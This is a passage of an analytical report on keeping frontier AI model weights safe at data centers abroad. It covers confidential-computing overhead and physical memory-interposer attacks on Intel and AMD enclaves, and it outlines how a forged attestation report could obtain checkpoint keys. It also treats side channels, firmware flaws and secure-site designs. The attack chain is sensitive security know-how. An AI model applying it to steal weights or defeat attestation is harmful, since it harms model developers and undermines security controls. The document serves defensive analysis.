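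Confidential mode can slow a server considerably if it keeps switching models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on a single H100 that could serve only one at a time. Without confidential mode, the server processed 45 to 70% more requests and latency was 20 to 30% lower. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the server met the deadline for about 70% of requests in normal mode and 50% in confidential mode. The paper attributes most of the difference to encrypting and decrypting the models as they loaded.

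A model that stays in memory can also run slowly in confidential mode, for a less obvious reason. To generate each token, the CPU sends the GPU a long series of small programs called kernels. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits one. In their test of a 9-billion-weight model on one Blackwell B200, the software made about 185 submissions per step:

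185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A normal step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the server lost a third of its speed. Encrypting the data took almost no time. Bundling the kernels so that the CPU submits them all at once remedies the slowdown. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while it copies each new token back to the CPU, which cut another model's throughput by 34 to 39%. After the researchers patched this, a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU typically lost about 1%.

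With several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them becomes the main cause of slowdown. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, ran about 3% slower on eight B200s and 1.5% slower on four when generating answers of 2,048 tokens. With 256-token answers, the slowdown on eight GPUs rose to 14%, because reading the prompt requires heavy traffic between GPUs and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

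Nvidia claims up to 98% of normal inference performance on Blackwell, which agrees with the better of these results. Both sources have an interest in the outcome. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers think the slowdown is small. However, they also publish their unfavorable configurations, and they compared both modes on the same machine.

Microsoft's Azure cloud already offers confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs, as Lee and colleagues note. If a model fits into one protected server, the slowdown is no longer a strong argument against confidential inference.

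### Training inside one server

Training moves far more data because the GPUs exchange gradients at every step. Training the trillion-weight model also takes much more memory. Its 14 TB training state and 2 TB of gradients would fill 56 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or seven servers, without leaving room for the text the model is processing. A frontier run uses thousands of GPUs to finish in a reasonable time.

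Experiments with confidential training began on much smaller systems. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, added a TEE to an accelerator from Graphcore, a British chip company. They measured less than 5% overhead when training standard neural networks on a development board, and the extra circuits took up less than 1% of the chip. Each chip kept its data in about 900 MB of on-chip memory, so data moving between memory and processor did not need to be encrypted. Holding 2 TB of weights in such memory would take more than 2,000 chips, and the prototype did not encrypt the links between chips. The measured overhead is therefore weak evidence of what the overhead would be in a large run.

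Lee and colleagues examined those links for data-parallel training, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different text. After each batch, the GPUs combine their gradients in a ring. With *n* GPUs, each one divides its gradients into *n* pieces. It passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After *n* − 1 rounds, every GPU has the final sum for one piece, and it takes another *n* − 1 rounds to distribute these sums to all the others. In confidential mode, a GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives in each round. If a training step involves *k* such exchanges, every GPU performs

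4*k*(*n* − 1)

cryptographic operations. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion weights, needed 142 exchanges per step. On four GPUs this comes to 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations, and a step took 41.6 times as long as normal. The average slowdown across six models was 8.68 times.

The amount of data grows much more slowly than the number of operations. With *n* GPUs, each sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of its gradients, which never exceeds twice their size. The slowdown therefore came mostly from the fixed overhead of sending many small messages. When the researchers combined the gradients into fewer, larger messages, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell to 3.03 times.

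These results are probably too pessimistic for current hardware. Nvidia had not yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption in their own software. They checked the emulation against a real H100, but only on a single GPU, so the check did not cover traffic between GPUs. GPT-2-XL also processed only one text per GPU at a time, which left little computation to hide the delays. Asad and Grunseid later measured training on eight real B200s with Nvidia's own NVLink encryption and found much smaller performance losses.

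| Study | Hardware | Model | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Graphcore development board | Standard neural networks | Less than 5% overhead |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6 times the step time |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 3.03 times the step time |
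| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13% longer steps |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 24% longer steps |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 11% longer steps |

The mixture-of-experts model in the last row uses only part of its weights for each token. Asad and Grunseid also divided each model among the GPUs, whereas the other study gave every GPU a full copy. Their main figure for training, 10 to 13%, is for 16-bit numbers. In 8-bit training, the GPUs finish their arithmetic sooner but still have to exchange as much data, so encryption takes up a larger share of each step. Developers who use 8-bit formats to save computing power should expect the higher overhead.

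### Training across thousands of accelerators

A loss of 10 to 25% is expensive at this scale but might be acceptable to protect a model that a government wants to steal. There is no comparable figure for traffic between servers, where confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell has a more basic problem.

Large clusters usually rely on GPUDirect RDMA for this traffic. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that it lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, without intermediate copies in the server's main memory. Confidential mode is meant to prevent that kind of outside access, and Asad and Grunseid report that it blocks GPUDirect RDMA completely. The data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU, using the slow bounce buffers at both ends. They did not measure how this affects performance.

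For a rough estimate, suppose each copy of the trillion-weight model is spread over 64 GPUs, and each GPU normally has a 400-gigabit network connection, or 50 GB per second. Each GPU holds about 31 GB of gradients and sends about 62 GB to combine them with the other copies' gradients. That takes 1.25 seconds over the normal connection and at least 6.2 seconds over the encrypted link to the CPU, which carries 10 GB per second. A run with long steps could do some of this transfer while it computes, but a run with short steps could spend most of its time waiting. The estimate leaves out the traffic among the 64 GPUs that share one copy of the model, which also has to cross between servers.

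The CPUs must also encrypt traffic before it enters the network, because Nvidia's architecture leaves this to the application. A developer could skip this step to save time, but would lose much of the protection. In setups where GPUs fetch slices of the weights from one another, the host could record the weights as they cross the network cables.

New hardware may remove the detour. A standard called TDISP lets a protected virtual machine accept a GPU or network card as a trusted device, with hardware encrypting the traffic between them. If both the GPU and the network card support it, direct transfers become possible again inside the protected area. An Nvidia white paper on Hopper and Blackwell describes this method alongside bounce buffers. But Asad and Grunseid wrote in 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested.

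Rubin reduces the traffic that has to leave the protected area. If its GPUs have at least as much memory as Blackwell Ultra's, one rack can hold more than 20 TB, enough for the full training state and gradients of the example model. The constant exchanges within one copy of the model would then stay inside the rack, and only the combined gradients would go to other racks, over InfiniBand or Ethernet. How well this works in confidential mode will depend on whether the racks can transfer data directly to each other.

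Training also makes attestation harder to manage. An inference program can run for a long time without changes, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect one well-designed program to serve many models. Researchers change training code all the time and have to review each new version before adding its hash to the approved list. If they approve changes without a proper review, an employee working for the host could add a few lines that write the weights to an unprotected disk, and attestation would still succeed. The missing profiling tools would slow down engineers looking for faults. A run on 10,000 GPUs uses 1,250 eight-GPU servers, so five restarts a day would mean 6,250 attestations a day. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to attest or to start a protected virtual machine.

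None of these studies reports a frontier-scale training run under confidential computing, and their training measurements use at most eight GPUs. A developer may have done such a run without publishing the results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention training a model entirely inside TEEs as one way to protect it from the beginning, possibly even from its owner, but their paper doesn't cover how to build such a system or how to secure the connections between accelerators, which training depends on most. Their alternative is to train on well-secured ordinary machines, encrypt the finished model for use in a TEE and destroy the unencrypted copies. If this were done abroad, the host could reach the unencrypted weights throughout training.

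In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues rank confidential computing fourth by importance but outside the top six by cost-effectiveness. The cost-effectiveness ranking starts with a shared library of security resources and specifications for testing defenses against top-tier attackers.

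## Can a government that holds the machines defeat confidential computing?

Confidential computing keeps a server's administrators from reading the weights, but it relies on hardware that someone in the building can open. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that broke the protection on Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. All three require physical access to a server, which a host government has.

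### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Each attack uses a memory interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, so the interposer handles only ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail record that ciphertext, and Battering RAM redirects it.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the WireTap attack on SGX, an Intel TEE that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. On third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4, an older type of memory, they extracted a key that let them forge attestation reports. This took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

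Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also works on DDR4 but covers AMD's SEV-SNP as well as SGX. KU Leuven says the interposer costs under 50 euros. It makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor does not guard. AMD's firmware checks for such duplicates when a server starts, because a 2024 attack had used them. The interposer behaves normally at first and starts redirecting addresses later "with just a flip of a switch", according to its designers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Intel acknowledges that the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX.

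*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to the TEEs that protect whole virtual machines. The researchers tested it on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. They extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated fully up to date. They also extracted a signing key from a protected virtual machine on the AMD machine, even though AMD's "ciphertext hiding" was on. That feature stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, but not a device attached to the memory wiring.

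| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| TEEs | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Records ciphertext | Redirects addresses | Records ciphertext |
| Main result | Attestation key | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation key; a program's signing key on AMD |

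TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. It takes about 15 minutes according to the forum post, but three minutes according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

Researchers had already tapped server memory in 2020, when *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that the memory addresses a protected program uses travel unencrypted and reveal its access patterns. Estimates at the time put the equipment for such work at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues say that a hobbyist could build their interposer from second-hand parts. A government could have afforded the earlier equipment, so the drop in price matters less than the drop in the skill required,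 which puts the attack within reach of a state not known for hacking.

### Why repeated data gives away keys

The three attacks share a cause. Server processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and the ciphertext of each block depends on three things:

*C* = Encrypt(*K*, *a*, *P*)

The ciphertext depends only on the memory key *K*, the block's physical address *a* and the data *P*. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice.

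Someone recording the traffic cannot decrypt a block, but can tell when the same value recurs at an address because the ciphertext repeats. If only a few values are possible there, the observer can learn which ciphertext stands for which value and use that to read later traffic. Cryptographic programs are vulnerable because they often sign a message by looking up entries in a small table, and the next few bits of the private key determine which entry they read. By matching ciphertexts, Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

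Battering RAM exploits the same property differently, by putting old ciphertext back at its original address. The ciphertext is still valid there, so the processor decrypts it as if it were current.

The weights themselves are much harder to read with a codebook. A 16-byte block holds eight 2-byte weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so few blocks in a large model are likely to repeat. A host that records memory traffic would therefore look for keys, which are all it needs if it already has the encrypted drives.

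### From a forged report to a decrypted checkpoint

The developer's key broker normally encrypts the data key with the public key in an attestation report, so that only the TEE that produced the report can decrypt it. With a stolen attestation key, the host can forge and sign a report that contains the hashes of the approved software and the host's own public key. The broker finds a valid signature that traces back to Intel and sends the data key. The host can then decrypt the checkpoint outside a TEE.

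The broker also expects a report from an Nvidia GPU. Chuang and colleagues bypassed this kind of check by presenting another computer's genuine Nvidia report as their own. They then ran a language-model application without any TEE protection while it passed Nvidia's attestation. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, Nvidia's system uses the CPU's protected virtual machine as its trust anchor, so a flaw in the CPU also undermines the GPU's protection.

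Unless the developer restricts which machines may request keys from the broker, the host can buy a server with the same type of processor and extract an attestation key from it in its own laboratory, where it controls the operating system and nobody is watching. It needs the developer's site only for the encrypted checkpoint and perhaps for a network connection that the broker accepts.

Splitting the model over thousands of GPUs does little to prevent this. A run on 10,000 GPUs uses 1,250 servers, and each needs only its own slice of the checkpoint after a restart. But if one data key encrypts the whole checkpoint, every server receives that key, and a single false attestation report is enough to obtain it.

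The developer could use a separate key for each slice, but in the earlier example 64 GPUs in eight servers hold a complete copy of the trillion-weight model, so the host would need eight keys rather than 1,250. The broker could also refuse to give any processor the key to more than one slice at a time, which would force the host to compromise several processors or collect slices over several restarts. This would help little when each accelerator fetches the rest of the weights from the others as it computes, because a falsely attested server that joined the run could receive the entire model within one training step.

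The broker would log a valid report in each case. The developer might notice a request made when no server had restarted, or two requests from the same processor in different places. A host would avoid the first sign by waiting for a real failure.

AMD's design makes one part of the attack harder. Intel keeps its attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can get at them, while AMD's chips use a separate security processor. But Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed without the attestation key. They took a private key directly from a running SGX program belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain, and used it to obtain the network's master key. In a training cluster, an attacker could similarly target the data key that a server holds in memory while it saves or reloads a checkpoint, even if the attestation key were protected.

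### What the chipmakers promise

Intel and AMD both responded that physical attacks are outside the scope of their products. Intel does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. It points to a 2021 paper in which it said that this type of memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. According to the forum post, AMD plans no firmware update.

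*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, says the threat model assumes that "the party that physically hosts the running hardware" will not mount invasive attacks on it. It argues that the 2025 attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside this model. On this reading, the technology has not failed, because the chips never offered protection against physical attacks. But at an overseas data center, the host is the party the developer wants to guard against.

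Schneier, a security writer, replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In an Ars Technica article reproduced by Wombatech (2025), HD Moore, who founded the security company runZero, made the narrower complaint that customers find it hard to know what they are buying, and that those who install such servers on their own premises may not realize that physical attacks are excluded. The vendors' documents do exclude physical attacks, as the vendors say, but a developer deciding whether to train abroad still needs protection against them.

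Another defense of confidential computing doesn't depend on stopping physical attacks. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the forum post, argues that its real purpose is to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive. A cloud provider would not order its staff to attack its own customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. The post's author accepts this for one provider in one legal system but doubts that it applies to others. That doubt seems justified for a host government, because the technicians who might reveal the theft would live under the government that ordered it, and the government would not be risking a cloud business.

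The post also describes an interposer as a "loud" attack at a large American provider, since someone has to get the equipment past armed guards, install it on a live system and retrieve the data. KU Leuven says that an attacker with access to the motherboard can leave no trace, and names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible means of access. These statements are compatible, because KU Leuven's concerns the machine and the post's concerns the people involved, whom a host government can choose.

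### Reading the GPU's memory and links

The 2025 attacks all target the memory modules attached to a CPU, but the weights are mostly in the accelerators' HBM. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) confirms that Nvidia's confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell does not encrypt the weights in HBM. Anyone who got past the access controls, by probing the hardware or subverting firmware, could read the weights without a key.

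Probing HBM is probably far harder than attaching an interposer. HBM has no slot to plug a device into, so an attacker would have to open the chip package and reach very fine wiring while the chip kept running. Jain and colleagues assume that someone with unrestricted physical control can always recover data "at some level", but they do not demonstrate probing HBM.

Splitting the model across GPUs helps the defender here. If 64 GPUs share one copy of the weights, each holds about 31 GB, so the host would have to repeat the attack on many chips at roughly the same stage of training. An inference server would be an easier target because eight GPUs can hold the whole model.

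The links between chips are more accessible. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network's weights exactly by passively watching the PCIe link between a CPU and a GPU. Confidential mode encrypts that link. But the GPU's driver runs inside the CPU's protected virtual machine, so an attacker who can extract keys from the CPU's memory may be able to get the link's keys too. Confidential mode leaves some other links unencrypted, such as those between GPUs in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and a host that taps one of these does not need to defeat a TEE.

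### Side channels that reveal weights

A side channel is information that leaks from how a program runs, such as its timing, its power use or the order in which it reads memory. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues used one to recover weights from inside Intel's SGX without touching the hardware (*Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, 2025).

An activation function is a simple calculation that a network applies to each neuron's output. Common implementations run different instructions for different inputs. Spielman and colleagues controlled the operating system, which let them interrupt the protected program after every instruction and see which areas of memory it had used. By varying the input and noting when the instructions changed, they could work out the weight applied to it.

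Researchers attacking Intel's SGX recovered every weight in the first layer of a small neural network with 11 inputs. They needed about 20 queries per weight to get within 1% on average, and 55 for more than five decimal places of precision. In deeper layers they recovered only some of the weights, under specific conditions. At 20 queries per weight, a trillion-weight model would take 2 × 10¹³ queries, or more than 600 years at a thousand queries per second. The method also relies on features of SGX that GPUs do not share, so it poses little direct threat to a frontier model.

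Other side channels may matter more. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing changes in ciphertext. Spielman and colleagues also cite attacks that recover whole models by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. They consider these less relevant to data centers because operators tightly control physical access. That reasoning fails if the host government controls the building, although measuring thousands of GPUs working together is very different from measuring one small chip.

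### Firmware and the supply chain

Attestation depends on firmware, the low-level software built into a chip or circuit board. Shen and Qin (2026) broke attestation on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan) using software alone, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

Each of these processors contains a secret root seed. AMD derives a signing key for each firmware version from a chain of hashes:

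*S*ᵢ₋₁ = Hash(*S*ᵢ)

Newer firmware receives a value closer to the root. It can calculate the values for older versions, but older firmware cannot calculate the newer ones because reversing a hash is impractical. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to impersonate a patched machine. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed, so they could calculate the key for any version and sign a false report that the machine was fully updated.

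The attack requires full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, which many servers allow through a remote management interface. The researchers disclosed both parts to AMD, in January and April 2026. Milan is the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and the researchers do not claim that newer chips have the same flaw. A developer could respond by refusing to release keys to any Milan processor.

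A host that runs the firmware can also attack through the tables that describe the hardware to a virtual machine when it starts. These tables can contain code that the operating system executes. The forum post describes an attack called BadAML, in which malicious tables gave the host access to the virtual machine's private memory. If attestation covers the tables, the developer can detect the change. According to the post, Intel's TDX can cover them when configured correctly, but Google's cloud did not publish the signed reference values needed to check them.

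Attestation is weakest against tampering before delivery. An attestation report lists a server's software and firmware, but not an extra circuit board (an interposer) fitted between the processor and its memory. If someone installed one in a customs warehouse, the server could pass every attestation check from its first day at the site. The developer would have to inspect the hardware to find it.

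### How far the public evidence goes

Nobody has publicly reported extracting a frontier model's weights from a production cluster by any of these methods. The 2025 researchers worked on their own machines, on test networks and on commercial software they ran themselves. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, though a government that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret.

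In the demonstration closest to the theft of a frontier model, a language-model application passed Nvidia's attestation while running without protection. A false machine can therefore satisfy the usual checks, but a developer's key broker might still reject it, since a careful developer would add other checks. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a short summary of the research, mentions that companies have already used TEEs to train proprietary AI models, but it doesn't give the models' size or explain how the companies release keys.

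The attacks in the three papers also covered only Intel and AMD processors, not the Vera CPUs in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. A developer planning a site around these racks would need to know whether Vera encrypts memory in the same deterministic way. Until it knows, it would be unsafe to assume that Vera is immune.

### Encryption that changes with every write

The most complete remedy is to make the ciphertext different each time. The processor would keep a counter *n* for each block, increase it with every write and include it in the encryption:

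*C* = Encrypt(*K*, *a*, *n*, *P*)

Repeated data would then no longer produce repeated ciphertext, so the codebook would not work. This property is called freshness. The processor would also store a short check value calculated from the ciphertext, the address and the counter. If someone altered the data or put back an old version, the check would fail.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers encrypted data differently on every write, but it protected at most 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up the stronger guarantees when it extended protected memory to as much as 1 TB on servers.

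The overhead comes from protecting the counters, because an attacker who could reset one could replay old data. The usual solution is a tree in which each level protects the counters below it, with the top level inside the processor. If memory is divided into 64-byte lines and each entry in the tree covers eight entries below it, protecting 512 MB takes 8 levels and protecting 1 TB takes 12. A single read may then require several more reads to check the tree, although the processor can keep frequently used parts on the chip. The counters and check values also take up memory.

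Existing servers cannot gain this protection through an update. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption engine with new microcode. Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic (*TEE Anchor*, September 2026). A data center that opens with current Intel and AMD servers would probably keep the weakness until the operator replaced them.

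Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offer a mode that adds a cryptographic check to memory. Intel says this gives additional protection against address-redirecting attacks such as Battering RAM. But the mode has no counter, so old data stored with its old check value could still pass. The check also doesn't stop TEE.fail, which only records traffic and leaves the memory unchanged.

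Developers can also add randomness in software. One proposal, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, pairs every 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter before encryption. This doubles the memory required, so it could be practical for a few keys but would take a lot of extra memory for a whole virtual machine. Developers cannot apply it to Intel's own attestation software, where TEE.fail found its most valuable key.

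### Lists of approved machines

If attestation cannot show that nobody has tampered with a machine, the developer can at least limit which machines receive keys. Chuang and colleagues recommend listing the individual processors that are in secure locations and refusing all others.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a recent version of this. Every processor with a modern TEE has a unique identifier, which appears either in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organization that manages the machine signs a certificate for that identifier. The verifier does the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier is on the organization's list. In Sakurai's tests on Intel's TDX, this added about 5 milliseconds.

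The list of approved processors works even against someone who has stolen an attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from. If the host stole a key from one of its own servers and used it to forge a report, the report would identify a processor that isn't on the list. The organization can also cancel a machine's certificate immediately instead of waiting for Intel or AMD to do it.

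Several similar schemes exist. AMD issues signing keys to registered cloud providers, but the keys work only on AMD processors and are not generally available to other organizations. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign for its machines, but they work only with Intel's TEEs. According to the forum post, the tools for this had not yet shipped, but Sakurai wrote in a later paper that Intel includes them in its attestation software. A design called Data Center Execution Assurance uses a separate security chip, which adds a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds and can have flaws of its own.

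Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines, and assumes that the organization is responsible for its premises and suppliers. For a site abroad, this leaves out the main threat. The host holds the approved machines, so it can attack one and send a forged report with an identifier that is on the list.

The list of certified servers is still worth having because it takes away the host's easiest option, attacking a server in private at no risk. The host would have to attack a listed machine at the site, or remove one and return it, and the developer might notice. To get this benefit, the developer should cancel a server's certificate as soon as the server goes offline for repair, and inspect the server before issuing a new one. The developer's own staff should sign the certificates, because if the local company that owns the building signed them,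 the host government could probably add a machine to the list.

### Hiding the layout of the weights

CloakLM tries to make stolen GPU memory difficult to use. AI software normally places weights in long, continuous stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the raw memory can often tell where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across memory in 2 MB pages, which it can move again later. It also fills the link between the CPU and the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying memory over it.

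Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. It reduced the continuous share of the memory they examined from more than 90% in normal operation to below 3%. Rearranging the memory took 1.5 to 3 seconds and had no measurable effect on how fast the models ran afterwards. The researchers reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model from copied memory in about eight hours without the defense, but could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time with it.

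An attacker in these tests tried different arrangements of the pages until the model gave a known correct answer. A government would have more than eight hours and could use better methods. Each 2 MB page still contains about a million unencrypted weights. A host with an earlier checkpoint of the same model could probably match many pages by comparing their numbers, since weights change only slightly between steps late in training. The machine must also store a map of where each page is, and anyone who can read that map can put the pages back in order.

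Jain and colleagues describe their aim as raising the attacker's costs rather than guaranteeing secrecy. They trust the server's operating system, hypervisor and firmware, all of which a host government might control. They tested on Nvidia's L40S, whose memory chips sit beside the processor instead of inside its package as HBM does, so the results are weak evidence of how hard HBM is to read.

The paper leaves training for later work, on the grounds that companies train on a few tightly controlled clusters and that the weights keep changing. Training abroad undermines the first reason. The changing weights offer only brief protection, because a host that copies them near the end of a run gets a model almost as good as the finished one.

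## What would a data center need to withstand its own host government?

Most known attacks on confidential computing require someone who can open a server and work on it undisturbed. A developer that can't rely on the chips alone has to control the building, the people inside it and everything that goes in or out. Two designs published in 2026 describe what this would take against the most capable states. One is a draft standard for sites that train and run frontier models, and the other is RAND's plan for a more restricted site that only runs models that are already trained.

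### What the two designs require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. The task force now has about a hundred technical specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as construction and chip design. It assumes an attacker in the top class of RAND's scale, with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

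The standard puts all sensitive work on a network with no outside connections (an "air gap"). Within that network, machines that hold the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Programs must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before they run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave. With a limit of half a megabit per second, stealing the 2 TB model in the earlier example over the network would take a year. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

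The building follows US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. It has an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, double-door vestibules, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Enclave racks need 100 decibels of shielding, which lets through one ten-billionth of a radio signal's power. Only people with the highest of five vetting levels may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. The 5-minute limit seems to apply here, because a running accelerator can't be locked in a container.

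The standard also calls for accelerators that control their own memory, deny the server's CPU access to it, and detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted. Nvidia's Blackwell falls short, according to the standard, because its memory isolation depends on the CPU's TEE. Chipmakers would have to add the missing features before they finalize a chip's design.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design that removes far more of an ordinary data center's functions. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and passes data between them through data diodes. A diode has a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with no return path, so an attacker who takes over the receiving side can't send anything back through it. RAND also calls for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component does exactly what its specification allows. Such proofs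 are practical only for small, simple components, which is one reason to build special-purpose equipment with few features.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a slide deck Comer co-wrote as a RAND researcher, makes similar choices. It proposes fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, few people on site and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. Comer and Young see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data center.

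### Who controls the surroundings

Both designs are meant to stop hostile states, but several of their protections depend on the host government being friendly, or at least neutral. The standard lets a secure network span distant sites but doesn't discuss a site whose host government is the attacker.

| | What the standard asks for | What a host government controls |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and alarms | A response within 5 or 15 minutes | Permits for guards and their weapons, and the police who would reinforce them |
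| Entry | Vestibules, two vetted people, escorts for everyone else | Visas, and officials who may demand entry |
| Construction | An unbroken, shielded shell | Building permits, inspectors and often the local contractors |
| Power and cooling | Equipment that hides patterns in power use | Utilities that can measure or cut the supply |
| Parts and repairs | X-ray, electrical and tamper checks | Customs, which can delay or open shipments |
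| Staff | Background checks, interviews and regular rescreening | Residence permits, and pressure on relatives who live locally |

A developer could reduce some of these risks by bringing its own construction crew, shipping sensitive parts under guard and testing them on arrival, and employing technicians whose families live elsewhere. Keeping two vetted people on site around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. Each repair team without top-level vetting would need another escort. The staff would still live in the host's territory for months at a time, and the host could refuse to renew their visas.

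Vetting staff is already difficult at home. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a disclosure form modeled on the US government's clearance form, but acknowledges that private companies can't match a government's checks and may need official help. It lists screening rules for foreign citizens and international offices as an open question. Thiergart considers US clearances too slow for the industry and says that AI companies depend on many technical staff who are not US citizens. Allowing only cleared Americans to work at an overseas site would therefore exclude many of the people who know the systems best.

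The supply chain includes more than chips. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Commerce Department map where data center components come from and use export licences, among other tools, to discourage sourcing from China. A similar licence condition could cover parts from the host's own suppliers, but a site can hardly avoid using local concrete, water and electricity.

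Private guards cannot replace a friendly police force. They can stop a burglar or delay a small team until help arrives, but if the intruders are the host's police, the people who would normally come to help work for the same government. A Brookings paper warns that no negotiated agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. The warning is about outside attacks such as Iran's, but it applies even more strongly when the host is the threat.

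The air gap also prevents the site from requesting keys from a service in Virginia. The standard allows the isolated network to include several secure buildings joined by encrypted links, with two encryption devices from different suppliers at each connection, so the key service could be in one of those buildings. But the fiber would still cross the host's territory, and the standard lists the security of long-distance links against states as unresolved. The developer could instead send keys by courier, but the keys would then have to stay on site between visits.

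### Seals, sensors and automatic erasure

If the host can get into the room, the last physical barrier is the case around the hardware. AMD's *Physical Security* explains how FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic devices, grades such cases. Its levels are separate from RAND's. At Level 2, a device must be tamper-evident, so opening it leaves a visible mark. At Level 3, it needs a strong case, and sensors on its covers and doors must trigger a mechanism that immediately erases its unprotected secrets.

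*SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires Level 3 for the encryption devices between buildings. It describes tamper protection for accelerators in general terms, with erasure as one possible response. A product that does this for frontier-scale hardware may be years away, since Gekker and colleagues describe the tamper-resistant weight module on their priority list as something for engineers to design and build.

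A seal is useful only if someone trustworthy inspects it before the host uses whatever it took. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for monitoring AI hardware between parties that don't trust each other's chips, treats guarding and inspection as prerequisites rather than relying on seals alone. A seal also can't show that someone added a memory interposer before the developer sealed the case. Neither seals nor case sensors would catch an administrator who copies weights through software.

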